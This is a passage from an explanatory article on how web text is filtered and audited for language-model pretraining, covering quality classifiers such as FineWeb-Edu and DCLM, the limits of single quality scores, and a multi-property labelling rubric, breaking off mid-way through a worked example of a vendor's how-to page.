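# Auditing pretraining text with language models on many quality properties

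## How web text is chosen for training, and what an audit adds

Pretraining is the first stage in making a large language model, before training on particular tasks and on human feedback. The model processes a very large body of text, its pretraining corpus, and learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Web pages are the most common source of this text, and developers discard most of the pages they collect. They usually decide what to keep by a quality score, a single number that a small, fast model gives to each document. A newer approach has a language model label each document on many separate properties, such as how complete its text is or how far commercial interests distort it, and uses the labels to produce an audit, which describes what the corpus contains.

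Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, crawl the web themselves. That takes money and expertise, so many corpora start instead from Common Crawl, a free collection of web snapshots that goes back to 2007. The August 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), and about a third of those pages have addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) puts the whole archive at more than 250 billion pages.

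Much web text is useless for training as it stands. Pages contain menus, boilerplate and gibberish, and the same page reappears in later snapshots and on mirror sites. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) notes that such unnatural language can harm the trained model, possibly because few people use models for anything like it, and that repeated text does harm too. But filtering too hard can leave too little text, since a general-purpose model needs a great deal of it and developers prefer to train on it only once or a few times.

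*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how many documents remained after each filtering step for an English corpus built from twelve years of web crawls. The crawls contained 184.9 billion documents, and removing exact copies left 41.4 billion. A blacklist of spam and adult sites reduced that to 39.1 billion, hand-written rules to 34.2 billion, and a model-based filter to 23.2 billion, or about one in eight of the original documents. Removing copies therefore eliminated far more documents than all the later steps combined. With the customary thresholds, the hand-written rules would have left 12.7 billion documents instead of 34.2 billion, partly because a rule against pages with too few letters also removes mathematics.

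### From rules to classifiers

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus of 2019, was filtered with hand-written rules. Its builders took one monthly snapshot and dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They also dropped every document that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word from a list of obscenities. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) count 1.4 trillion tokens of English before the rules were applied and 156 billion after.

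Rules like these take little compute but are fairly imprecise. Penedo and colleagues tested several of C4's rules by training ablation, which means training models on corpora that differ in one respect and comparing the results. The punctuation rule helped the most, but it removed around 30% of all tokens, so they replaced it with a milder version that removed about 10%. Adjusting rules in this way does not catch text that is grammatical but worthless. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes a Turkish language model, reports that its own rules missed gambling pages, advertising, and text written to rank well in search results.

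CCNet, a pipeline from 2020, used perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is. A simple statistical model learns word sequences from Wikipedia. Each web document then gets the value

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | the words just before wᵢ) )

where N is the number of words in the document and p is the probability that the Wikipedia model assigns to each word in turn. A low value means that the document runs much as Wikipedia does, and the pipeline keeps it. This is a good way to get rid of garbled text. But fluent nonsense also gets a low value, as Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, point out, while code and conversation get a high one.

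The third method, the quality classifier, was also in use by 2020. OpenAI trained one for GPT-3 on Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and used it to pick out similar pages from Common Crawl. This filtering and the removal of duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The methods therefore developed alongside one another, and most pipelines still combine them. Two public recipes for training the classifier followed in 2024, with experiments showing how much the choice of training examples matters.

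### The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM recipes

FineWeb-Edu starts from FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Penedo and colleagues had already cleaned with rules. They drew 460,000 pages at random from one snapshot and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a large model from Meta, score each page from 0 to 5 for educational value. The scale is additive:

- one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even alongside "advertisements and promotional material";
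- another for touching on matters pertinent to education, however superficially or messily;
- a third for coherent text that introduces ideas from a school curriculum;
- a fourth for something close to a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant matter;
- a fifth for a page perfectly suited to teaching children.

The prompt sets the scale at school level so that the model does not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The model writes a justification of up to 100 words, then gives the total score.

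Running such a large model over all of FineWeb would be very expensive, so Penedo and colleagues used distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the large one's labels. An existing small model turns each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the page's content, and a linear regression learns to predict Llama's score from the embedding. They trained the regression on 410,000 of the scored pages and held back the other 50,000 for testing. The resulting filter keeps document x when w·e(x) + b rounds to 3 or more, where e(x) is the embedding and the regression learns w and b. On the test pages, the filter reached an F1 score of 82%, which combines the share of selected pages that Llama scored 3 or more with the share of all such pages that the filter selected. This score measures agreement with Llama's labels, which were not checked against human judgements for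 this test.

They then applied the rule to all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 GPU-hours, and kept 1.3 trillion. They chose the threshold of 3 to balance performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, which improves with filtering, against performance on other benchmarks. A model of 1.71 billion parameters trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects, against 33% for the same model trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

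In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built the DCLM classifier from about 200,000 examples of text they wanted more of and the same number of random web documents. The wanted text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from highly rated posts on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. They trained a fastText classifier, a very fast model that uses little more than words and word pairs, to tell the two groups apart rather than to predict a quality score. They then kept the 10% of web documents that the classifier ranked highest.

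When such a classifier is trained on equal numbers of chosen and random documents, its ideal output for document x is g(x) / (g(x) + r(x)), where g(x) is how probable the document is among the chosen texts and r(x) is how probable it is among the random ones. The score therefore ranks documents by how much they resemble the chosen examples, relative to the ordinary web, so the ranking depends heavily on who chose the examples and why. When Li, Fang and colleagues replaced the instructions and forum posts with Wikipedia, the trained model's average on 22 tasks fell from 41.0 to 35.7, on a scale where random guessing scores 0. Selecting for resemblance to question-and-answer text also has side effects. In *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), a classifier built the same way ranked some well-formed news-style text at the very bottom.

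The fastText classifier still beat its rivals in a comparison on smaller models, with an average of 30.2, against 29.0 for perplexity filtering and 28.6 for asking a language model directly whether each document was helpful. These averages measure benchmark performance. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), which runs ten of these classifiers side by side, is unusually careful to use "quality" to mean only "a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining", which is itself a proxy for benchmark performance.

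Both recipes are in everyday use in 2026. The training corpus for *EngGPT2* (2026) includes FineWeb-Edu as published. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) kept the FineWeb-Edu prompt and sample but replaced the annotator with an openly licensed model to avoid the restrictions in Llama's licence, then rescored all 24.5 billion documents in FineWeb. Hugging Face used a similar procedure to build *FinePDFs-Edu* from PDFs in 69 languages.

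The Turkish developers rebuilt the 0–5 scale from about 6,000 scored documents and distilled twice. They first trained a mid-sized classifier on the language model's rubric-based scores, which it matched exactly 70.7% of the time. They then trained a much faster classifier on the first classifier's keep-or-discard decisions. *MoganBert-TR* reports 94.4% agreement between the two classifiers, which does not measure how often the faster one agrees with the language model.

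*Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) uses DCLM's design, training a classifier to distinguish chosen text from web text, with 100,000 chosen documents per language. *GneissWeb* (2025) combines this design with language-model ratings by running the DCLM classifier alongside another whose positive examples include pages that a model rated as highly educational.

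The larger change is in how developers use the score. DCLM applied a single cutoff to all documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) sorts documents by topic, discards the bottom 40% within each topic, and repeats the best of the rest up to seven times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows a similar approach with its own classifier, grouping documents with similar scores into twenty quality tiers, each with its own repeat rate. In corpora like these, the score is still one number per document, but it now determines how many times the model sees a page as well as whether it sees it.

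### Filtering and auditing

*A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) divides every selection method into two parts. A utility function gives each document a number, and a selection mechanism uses that number to decide whether to drop, keep or repeat the document. A filter needs both parts, but an audit needs only something like the utility function, and it can use several functions and produce results other than numbers. An audit measures prevalence, the share of documents in the corpus that have a given label.

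Suppose a firm that sells soil-testing kits publishes a tutorial on soil acidity. The tutorial is complete, well written and correct about the chemistry, but each stage of the explanation ends with a reason to buy the kit. It might well score three points on the FineWeb-Edu scale. It would then stay in the corpus, and its score would not distinguish it from a neutral but patchy page that also received three. Separate labels would record high content integrity (the text is whole and technically intact), high educational value and high commercial bias. Developers would still have to decide whether to keep the page, and one who needs more chemistry text may decide differently from one who worries about a model that recommends products.

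The models that Idahl and colleagues released work this way, with 18 properties per document, including commercial bias. *Essential-Web v1.0* attaches labels in 12 categories to each of 23.6 billion documents so that users can choose their own filters. The same labels can be used both to describe a corpus and to filter it. Li, Zhou and colleagues scored documents on nine dimensions before cleaning to see which kinds of document each later step removed, then used four of those scores to remove documents. The two uses need different evidence, because a developer can justify a filter by the benchmark results of the model trained on the filtered text, but those results do not establish how common a property is in the documents.

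People audited web corpora before language models could do the labelling. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited 51 volunteers to read about 100 lines from each of 205 single-language corpora and mark each line as correct, mistranslated, in the wrong language, or not language at all. At least 15 of the corpora had no usable text, and in 87 less than half was usable. Most of these problems had gone unreported because developers judged such corpora by the models trained on them, and tested those models mainly in widely spoken languages. Averages weighted by size also hid the problems. In mC4, the multilingual counterpart of C4, 93% of sentences were correct when languages were weighted by size, but 72% when they were weighted equally. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest documentation as an alternative to filtering, because a noisy corpus can still be useful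 to someone who knows what is wrong with it.

Dodge and colleagues conducted the other audit that later work builds on, using mostly automatic statistics and a little reading by hand. They examined both the text in C4 and the text that had been filtered out of it, and found patterns that a benchmark score for a model trained on C4 would not have revealed. They took 100,000 documents that the obscenity list had excluded and grouped them by topic. The largely sexual groups held 31% of the documents, and the other groups included some on science, medicine, law and politics. The list had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English, based on a statistical model's estimates of dialect.

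People can read only a tiny fraction of a corpus of billions of documents. The volunteers covered at most about 0.002% of the sentences in any of the five collections they examined, and 100 lines could take up to two hours when the reader did not know the language. A sample of 100 lines is enough to show that a corpus is mostly junk, but nine in ten such samples would contain no example of a defect that occurs in one line per thousand. Idahl and colleagues have published labels for more than three billion documents, enough to count rare defects and rare combinations of properties. However, those labels all come from a single model of 4 billion parameters, which learned to produce them almost entirely from the output of larger models.

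## What a single quality score measures and what it hides

Take the soil-testing tutorial again and compare it with two other pages on soil acidity: a set of class notes that breaks off halfway but sells nothing, and a plain page with small faults of both kinds. Suppose a developer labels all three on content integrity (I), educational value (E) and freedom from commercial bias (C), each from 0 for the worst to 4 for the best, and combines the labels into one quality score:

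q = 0.25·I + 0.5·E + 0.25·C

| Page | I | E | C | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's tutorial | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Broken-off notes | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Plain page | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Any threshold keeps all three pages or none. Ties like this are common. Of the 125 possible combinations of labels, 12 give a score of exactly 2.5, including the one for a complete and unbiased page with an educational value of only 1.

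Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Suppose the developer wants the plain page and neither of the others. All three have the same educational value, so only the weights on integrity and commercial bias matter. For the plain page to outscore the tutorial, 2·w_I + 2·w_C must exceed 4·w_I, so w_C must be larger than w_I. For it to outscore the notes, the same sum must exceed 4·w_C, so w_I must be larger than w_C. No weights satisfy both conditions, but requiring a score of at least 2 on each of the two labels selects only the plain page.

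A better formula, such as taking the lowest of the labels, could handle this case, but it would still produce one number. Raising a threshold on one number only removes documents, so the developer gets a series of corpora, each contained in the last. If one model needs complete pages, including biased ones, and another needs unbiased pages, including incomplete ones, no single score can produce both corpora, because neither contains the other.

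Quality scores used in practice mix several properties, though they are seldom weighted sums of named ones. The FineWeb-Edu rubric awards points for subject matter, coherence and style, and the absence of irrelevant material. Idahl and colleagues argue that legal analysis and technical specifications can contain deep reasoning and still score low because they weren't written for teaching, while a page with outdated or private information can score high.

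### What a good-versus-random classifier ranks by

Classifiers of the DCLM kind have no rubric, so their ranking depends entirely on the two groups of documents in their training. Let p_HQ(x) be the probability of document x in the chosen, "high-quality" set, and p_LQ(x) its probability in the web corpus. With equal numbers of training examples from each, the classifier's average loss on document x is proportional to

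−p_HQ(x)·log s(x) − p_LQ(x)·log(1 − s(x))

where s(x) is its output, between 0 and 1. The loss is lowest where p_HQ(x)/s(x) = p_LQ(x)/(1 − s(x)), which gives the ideal output mentioned earlier:

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by p_LQ(x) gives t/(1 + t), where t is the likelihood ratio p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x). This increases with t, so the classifier ranks documents by that ratio rather than by how typical they are of the chosen set.

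The two orders can differ a great deal. Suppose one document has a probability of 10 in the chosen set and 10 in the web corpus, in some tiny unit, and a second has probabilities of 2 and 0.1. The first is five times as typical of the chosen set, but it scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.95. For the same reason, a kind of text that is plentiful on the web and scarce in the chosen set has a low ratio, however good the writing.

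A real classifier only approximates the formula, using whatever features separate the two groups. Li and colleagues suspected that leftover boilerplate could become one of these features in the DCLM classifier. Document length is another. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier trained on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with model-written answers, gave higher scores to shorter documents because OpenOrca's texts are shorter than most web pages. Choosing different OpenOrca texts did not remove the bias, which disappeared only when they chose web examples of matching length.

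### Better benchmarks without closer resemblance

Developers often justify these classifiers by saying that they would train on the chosen set itself if it were large enough, and that the classifier finds more text like it. Nait Saada and colleagues tested this on RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens. They built classifiers from five chosen sets: OpenOrca, the DCLM mixture of instructions and forum posts, the knowledge-heavy KnowledgePile, mathematical web pages, and questions from the ARC-Easy science test. For each classifier, they kept various top-scoring fractions of the corpus and trained models of 350 million parameters on about 8 billion tokens, without repeating any text.

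Accuracy on ARC-Easy generally rose as they kept a smaller fraction of the corpus, except with the mathematical set, where the strictest filtering lowered it, probably because the selected text was too specialised. They also measured each model's loss on the chosen set that had guided its filter. If the filter were finding text similar to that set, the loss should have fallen steadily as the filter became stricter. It did so only when the chosen set was ARC-Easy. For the other four sets, it fell at first and then rose. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the chosen set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

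Nait Saada and colleagues interpret the rising loss as a sign that the filtered corpus is getting further from the chosen set. If a model had learned its training text perfectly, its loss on the chosen set would equal a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Models this small do not learn their training text perfectly, so the loss measures the distance only roughly. Still, the U-shape is hard to reconcile with the idea that stricter filters find ever closer matches.

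They explain this with the ratio t(x) = p_HQ(x)/p_LQ(x). A filter that keeps documents with t above a cutoff τ produces a corpus in which each remaining document x has a probability proportional to p_LQ(x), which equals p_HQ(x)/t(x). The filtered corpus is therefore a reweighted version of the chosen set, in which documents below the cutoff have a weight of zero and the others have a weight proportional to 1/t. In effect, the filter discards the part of the chosen set that looks like ordinary web text and keeps web documents that resemble the rest.

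To check this, they sorted KnowledgePile into ten groups by classifier score. As filtering became stricter, the models' loss fell steadily on the top group and rose sharply on the bottom group, and averaging all ten groups produced the U-shape. The higher groups were also closer to the ARC-Easy questions in an embedding space. Further training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the top group alone improved its ARC-Easy accuracy, but training it on all of KnowledgePile did not. So stricter filtering can improve benchmark results while moving the corpus away from the chosen set, because it drops the part of that set least like the benchmark.

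This account fits a comparison with importance sampling, which is meant to reproduce the chosen set's distribution. With OpenOrca as the chosen set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than the classifier's models but did worse on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy as the chosen set, where the target and test match, importance sampling did better on both measures.

Another of their experiments does not clearly support their conclusion that filtering can beat training on the chosen set itself. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus, treated that as a new, practically unlimited chosen set, trained a second classifier on it, and kept the top 1%. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. The chosen set here was already filtered web text, so the experiment also compares a strict filter with a loose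 one, and their other experiments had already shown that strict filters tend to win.

### The data-conditioning test

Nait Saada and colleagues also ask whether a classifier's score deserves to be called quality at all. They propose a test, which they call data-conditioning. A dataset D_clean is better conditioned than D_dirty if

L(model trained on D_clean, tested on D_dirty) ≤ L(model trained on D_dirty, tested on D_dirty)

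where L is the loss in predicting text and both models train on the same amount of data. With perfect training this could hardly happen, since nothing should prepare a model for dirty text better than dirty text. It does happen in practice, because training is imperfect and a model can learn the regularities of language faster from clean examples.

They first built datasets with a clear order of "quality" by shuffling the tokens in a varying share of the documents. The test mostly recovered the right order, in that models trained on datasets with fewer shuffled documents also did better on datasets with more. The exception was models trained on entirely unshuffled text, which had seen no shuffled documents. The pattern changed little between 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

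Subsets selected by an OpenOrca classifier showed no such order. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided the corpus into separate score bands, models trained on a middle band predicted both the bottom 30% and the top 5% better than models trained on those bands. The researchers suggest the middle bands may be more varied.

A filter can fail this test and still be useful, because few developers care how well a model predicts spam, and text can be valuable for one purpose without helping a model predict other kinds of text. But the result suggests that the scores behave more like a measure of style or subject matter than a scale from corrupt to clean. Training on text of one style or subject does not necessarily help a model predict text of another.

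### Educational scores and Wikipedia style

Classifiers like FineWeb-Edu's instead imitate a language model's scores on a written rubric. Such a score could in principle depend on a page's content and not its presentation. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this by changing only the presentation. They had Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb documents in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with the FineWeb-Edu classifier and two others that Nvidia built in the same way, using labels from different language models.

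| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Nvidia, Mixtral labels | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Nvidia, Nemotron labels | 1.18 | 1.59 |

A filter accepts or rejects each document by comparing its score with a threshold, so even a rise of 0.3 or 0.4 on a five-point scale can change which documents it keeps. At the usual threshold of 3, between 5% and a little over 7% of the documents went from rejected to accepted, depending on the classifier. (For FineWeb-Edu, the paper's abstract gives about 7% and its main text 6%.) The real FineWeb-Edu filter keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. Although this figure counts tokens rather than documents, a change of style alone would evidently admit a lot of text relative to what the filter normally keeps.

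Rewriting raised the score of a customer's review of a chocolate-flavoured tea from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes. The rewritten version has a heading and refers to the customer as "the user", but it contains the same facts. A blog post inviting readers to reply with haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79, while the score of a lesson on binary code, initially 4.17, hardly changed. In a further test with 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas, the rewritten versions scored higher on average in every area.

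The rewriting may really improve these texts. The rubric includes coherence and clear style, so a tidier page should score somewhat higher. There is also evidence from training. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, had a smaller model rewrite the low-quality documents in their corpus in Wikipedia style, then compared 8-billion-parameter models trained with and without the rewriting. With rewriting, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 52.5 to 54.0, but MMLU fell from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting introduced some false information, though they did not check the rewritten text against the originals.

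So a higher score after rewriting may be correct if "quality" means usefulness for training, but it is a problem if the score is supposed to measure educational value, because readers can learn no more from the rewritten tea review than from the original. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz do not report whether people found the rewritten pages more educational than the originals, though their human raters gave lower scores overall than the language model that supplied the labels. They also point out that people could exploit this sensitivity to style to get their pages into training corpora.

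Classifiers trained to separate good documents from random ones may also be responding to style. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, a classifier trained on Nordic languages ranked French documents almost as a French-trained one did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection had a higher average accuracy than one trained on the French classifier's selection. The Nordic classifier evidently relies little on French vocabulary, but the experiment could not show whether it relies on meaning or only on formatting that the examples chosen as good share across languages.

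### How much of the score is subject matter

Penedo and colleagues examined how their FineWeb-Edu filter changed the mix of subjects. They took 50,000 documents from FineWeb and 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu, grouped them by similarity, and compared the share of each corpus in the 100 densest groups. After filtering, education, history, culture and politics took up a larger share, while business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and real estate took up a smaller one.

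They also measured how well models trained on each corpus predicted text from many sources. The FineWeb-Edu model generally did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the FineWeb model generally did better on the general web, tweets in African American English, and Reddit. Part of this difference is desirable in an educational filter. But a page about commercial leases may score low because of its topic or because it is badly written, and the score does not show which.

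Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, estimated how much of the filter's benefit comes from this change of mixture. They sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. They then trained models on text with the same mixture of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu filter selects, but without using the filter to choose individual pages. This kept up to 84% of the filter's benchmark gain, so topic and format labels could have provided most of the educational score's benefit in these experiments. Matching only the DCLM classifier's mixture did considerably worse, so the DCLM classifier depends more on differences between pages of the same kind.

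Wettig and colleagues also looked for the best mixture for each of two benchmarks. The best mixture for MMLU contained much more science and technology, and more academic writing. The best mixture for HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense in which the model picks the most likely continuation of a description, contained more tutorials and more pages on hobbies, homes and fashion. Any single ranking of documents is a compromise between these mixtures.

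### How Nemotron-CC builds its tiers

Su and colleagues tried to get around the preferences of any one classifier by combining three. They had two language models, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B, score the educational value of the same 460,000 pages that Penedo and colleagues had used, and trained one regression on each set of scores. The third classifier was DCLM's. For each classifier they ranked all the documents and cut the ranking into 20 groups of about 5%, numbered from 0 at the bottom to 19 at the top. A document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers:

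b(x) = max(b₁(x), b₂(x), b₃(x))

They then merged the 20 groups into five quality tiers according to benchmark results. For each group, they took a model that was 70% of the way through training and continued training it on 50 billion tokens, 34% of them from that group. Group 19 scored far above the rest and became the "high" tier. Group 18 became "medium-high", groups 12 to 17 "medium", groups 7 to 11 "medium-low" and groups 0 to 6 "low". The differences among groups 12 to 18 were marginal, so the line between "medium" and "medium-high" reflects little difference in benchmark results.

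Taking the maximum lets a high score on one criterion outweigh low scores on the others. A page with group numbers 19, 2 and 2 goes into the high tier, while a page with 17, 17 and 17 goes into the medium tier. A page goes into the low tier only if all three classifiers place it in the bottom 35%.

Su and colleagues used a generous rule because they wanted enough text to train for 15 trillion tokens without much repetition, and each classifier alone found too little. They compared the selections of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers on one web snapshot. Developers use the two classifiers' scores for the same purpose and describe both as "quality", but of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated as high quality, only 10.1% were in both selections. The FineWeb-Edu classifier alone selected 35.4%, many of them from dictionaries and encyclopedias, and the DCLM classifier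 alone selected 54.4%, with more from blogs and fan sites.

Su and colleagues combined classifiers to label 25% of the text as high quality, compared with 8% to 14% for individual classifiers. A model trained on this larger selection scored slightly higher on average (59.4, against 59.0 for the best single classifier). They say they had time to try only one way of combining the scores, so it is not known whether an average, or a minimum on each score, would have done better.

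A single high score can also exempt a page from the checks for garbled and repetitive text. Su and colleagues found that the usual hand-written rules and perplexity filter removed 18% of the tokens that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly, so they stopped applying these checks to high-quality documents. In their test, the MMLU score improved by two points and the average of the other benchmarks barely changed.

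Combining the classifier scores differently would not make the tiers sensitive to a fault that none of the classifiers measures. Two of the three scores come from the same kind of educational rubric, and the third measures the likelihood ratio for instructions and forum answers. None of them separately measures commercial bias or content integrity, and the audit by Idahl and colleagues found heavily commercial and incomplete documents in the high tier.

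### The case for single scores

Single scores became standard because they work by the measure that developers use most. Wettig and colleagues compared the two best-known filters with the same unfiltered corpus, training models of 1 billion parameters on 29 billion tokens each:

| Benchmark | No quality filter | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 62.2 | 71.9 | 71.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
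| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| MMLU | 30.3 | 34.3 | 33.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.0 | 60.0 | 63.2 |
| WinoGrande | 56.1 | 57.7 | 58.8 |
| HellaSwag | 57.5 | 56.0 | 59.0 |
| PIQA | 71.3 | 69.9 | 70.5 |
| Social IQa | 49.9 | 47.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 51.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |

*Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) also reports a gain, with accuracy rising by 6% between the lowest and highest bands of a quality classifier for models of 1.3 billion parameters. In the cross-lingual experiments, filtering with a language-specific classifier raised average accuracy from 40.2% to 41.9% in Chinese and from 36.4% to 37.5% in Spanish.

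In the table, FineWeb-Edu's largest improvements are on the four tests that most resemble school or academic exams, and it does worse than no filter on three of the five commonsense tests. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of English-French models, suggests this may be because a rubric that rewards material suited to schools favours short questions with direct answers and brief reasoning, the format of many benchmarks. Benchmark scores would then overstate how useful filtered corpora are for other purposes. Such a rubric could also concentrate any benchmark questions that have leaked onto the web. If these questions all score in the top 5% and the developer keeps only that 5%, they become twenty times as common in the training text.

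There is some evidence that leaked benchmark questions do not explain the gains. Su and colleagues note that DCLM's MMLU score rose after leaked questions were removed, and that DCLM beat FineWeb on MMLU although FineWeb contained more leaked questions. The filters may still select text in the style of the benchmarks, which removing leaked questions would not change.

The other argument for a single score is that it takes less compute. The 4-billion-parameter model that Idahl and colleagues use for their 18 properties needs about 10 GPU-hours per million documents, or roughly 250,000 GPU-hours for a corpus the size of FineWeb. That is about forty times what the educational classifier needed on the same kind of GPU.

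Developers with a fixed budget of tokens have to rank documents, so they often combine separate labels into a single number. If they keep the labels, they can choose the formula later, change it for another model, and see which documents it lets through. Idahl and colleagues had not tested whether this leads to better models when they released their labels, because they had not trained any models on text filtered by them.

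## Defining the properties and labelling billions of documents

Idahl and colleagues label 18 properties, defined in a rubric of about 8,000 words. They wrote it over roughly two weeks for propella-1, a family of small language models that only label documents. They started with many candidate properties, merged those that overlapped, and dropped any that would not give developers a distinct way to filter text. They then ran trial rounds of labelling and found which definitions were unclear and which boundaries needed to move. This left 17 properties. Late in the process they added the 18th, a one-sentence description, so that English speakers could navigate text in languages they do not read.

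The properties form six groups (the number of possible labels is in brackets):

- core content: content integrity (4), content ratio, meaning how much of the page is text rather than menus and buttons (5), and content length (4);
- classification: the one-sentence description, content type, such as legal document or product review (18), business sector (37), and technical content, such as code or mathematics (7);
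- quality and value: content quality, which covers writing, substance and presentation (5), information density (5), educational value (5), and reasoning indicators, meaning how much logical reasoning the text contains (5);
- audience and purpose: audience level, from children to experts (6), commercial bias (5), and time-sensitivity, meaning how fast the text loses its value (4);
- safety and compliance: content safety, from safe to illegal (5), and whether the text identifies private individuals (2);
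- geographic relevance: regions (14) and countries (an open list).

Eleven of the properties have labels in a fixed order. Five others, including content type and business sector, allow several labels per document, so a film review with interview excerpts can be labelled as both a review and conversation.

Each property is on the list because a developer might want to filter by it. Idahl and colleagues include commercial bias, for instance, because they think marketing text may make a model less objective. A list chosen for filtering can leave gaps in an audit. Factual accuracy has no scale of its own and is covered mainly by content quality, where questionable information lowers a page's score.

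### Four scales and their decision rules

These are the full scales for four of the properties, from best to worst:

| Property | Label | What the document is like |
|---|---|---|
| Content integrity | complete | Whole text with a beginning, middle and end, and no obvious cuts |
| | mostly complete | Secondary parts missing, such as some of the comments, but the main message intact |
| | fragment | Significant parts missing, or text that stops mid-sentence |
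| | severely degraded | Scrambled characters, encoding errors or broken formatting that make the text unreadable |
| Commercial bias | none | Objective, with no promotional language |
| | minimal | Products may appear, but the tone stays balanced |
| | moderate | Promotion mixed with useful information |
| | heavy | Mainly promotion, with some information |
| | pure marketing | No real information beyond the promotion |
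| Information density | dense | Every sentence adds something, with little or no repetition |
| | adequate | Most of the text adds something, with reasonable elaboration |
| | moderate | Useful information with noticeable padding and repeated points |
| | thin | Much of the text adds nothing new, and repetition is high |
| | empty | Mostly repetition, copied blocks or meaningless text |
| Educational value | high | Explicit teaching that builds from basic to advanced, with learning goals and examples |
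| | moderate | Some instruction, with explanations that carry over to other situations |
| | basic | Some explanation, but no systematic teaching |
| | minimal | Mainly information, entertainment or commerce |
| | none | Nothing to learn, as in a checkout page or legal boilerplate |

An annotator judging content integrity ignores menus and other page elements outside the main text, which are covered by a separate property, content ratio. A document with missing text is a fragment, and one with a technical fault is degraded. A document that was too long to process whole may end with a marker showing that the processing software cut it, and the annotator must not count this cut against it. The label "complete" may therefore describe only the part of a very long document that the annotator saw.

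The rubric for commercial bias has four indicators: whether the tone is objective or promotional, whether the main purpose is to inform or to sell, whether the text mentions alternatives and drawbacks, and how openly it urges the reader to act. The rubric has no formula for combining them, but it includes helpful examples, such as a company blog with useful information for moderate bias and a marketing article disguised as information for heavy bias.

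Information density depends on repetition within the document. The annotator looks for recurring phrases, duplicated paragraphs, circular reasoning, and template text mixed with real content. A concise page can therefore be dense even if many other pages contain the same facts.

Educational value has the most detailed rules of the four, including a short decision tree. The annotator takes the questions in order and stops at the first yes:

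1. Are there explicit learning goals or a syllabus? The label is high.
2. Are there step-by-step instructions with examples or exercises? The label is moderate.
3. Are there explanatory sections meant to teach the basics? The label is basic.
4. Is there any minor instructional element? The label is minimal.

If every answer is no, the educational value label is "none". Numbered steps with a list of requirements point to "basic", and practice tasks raise the label to "moderate". Heavy advertising or product pitches cap it at "minimal", unless the page has clear "instructional scaffolding" (a structure that supports learning). The educational value label therefore depends partly on commercial content, although commercial bias has its own scale.

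None of the four scales has numeric limits, so an annotator rating information density has to decide how much repetition is "noticeable" and how much is "high". By contrast, the top label for content ratio requires at least 90% meaningful content, and the top label for content length requires 2,000 words.

### Labelling a vendor's how-to page

Suppose the firm that sells soil-testing kits has another page, "How to correct acid soil in six steps". It starts with a list of what the reader needs and a short explanation of why plants grow poorly in acid soil. Three numbered steps follow, on taking samples, mixing them and testing them. A long paragraph after each step praises the firm's kit in almost the same words, dismisses cheaper kits without evidence, and links to the shop. These paragraphs make up more than half the text. The page breaks off mid-sentence in step three, with no marker to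 show that processing software cut it off.

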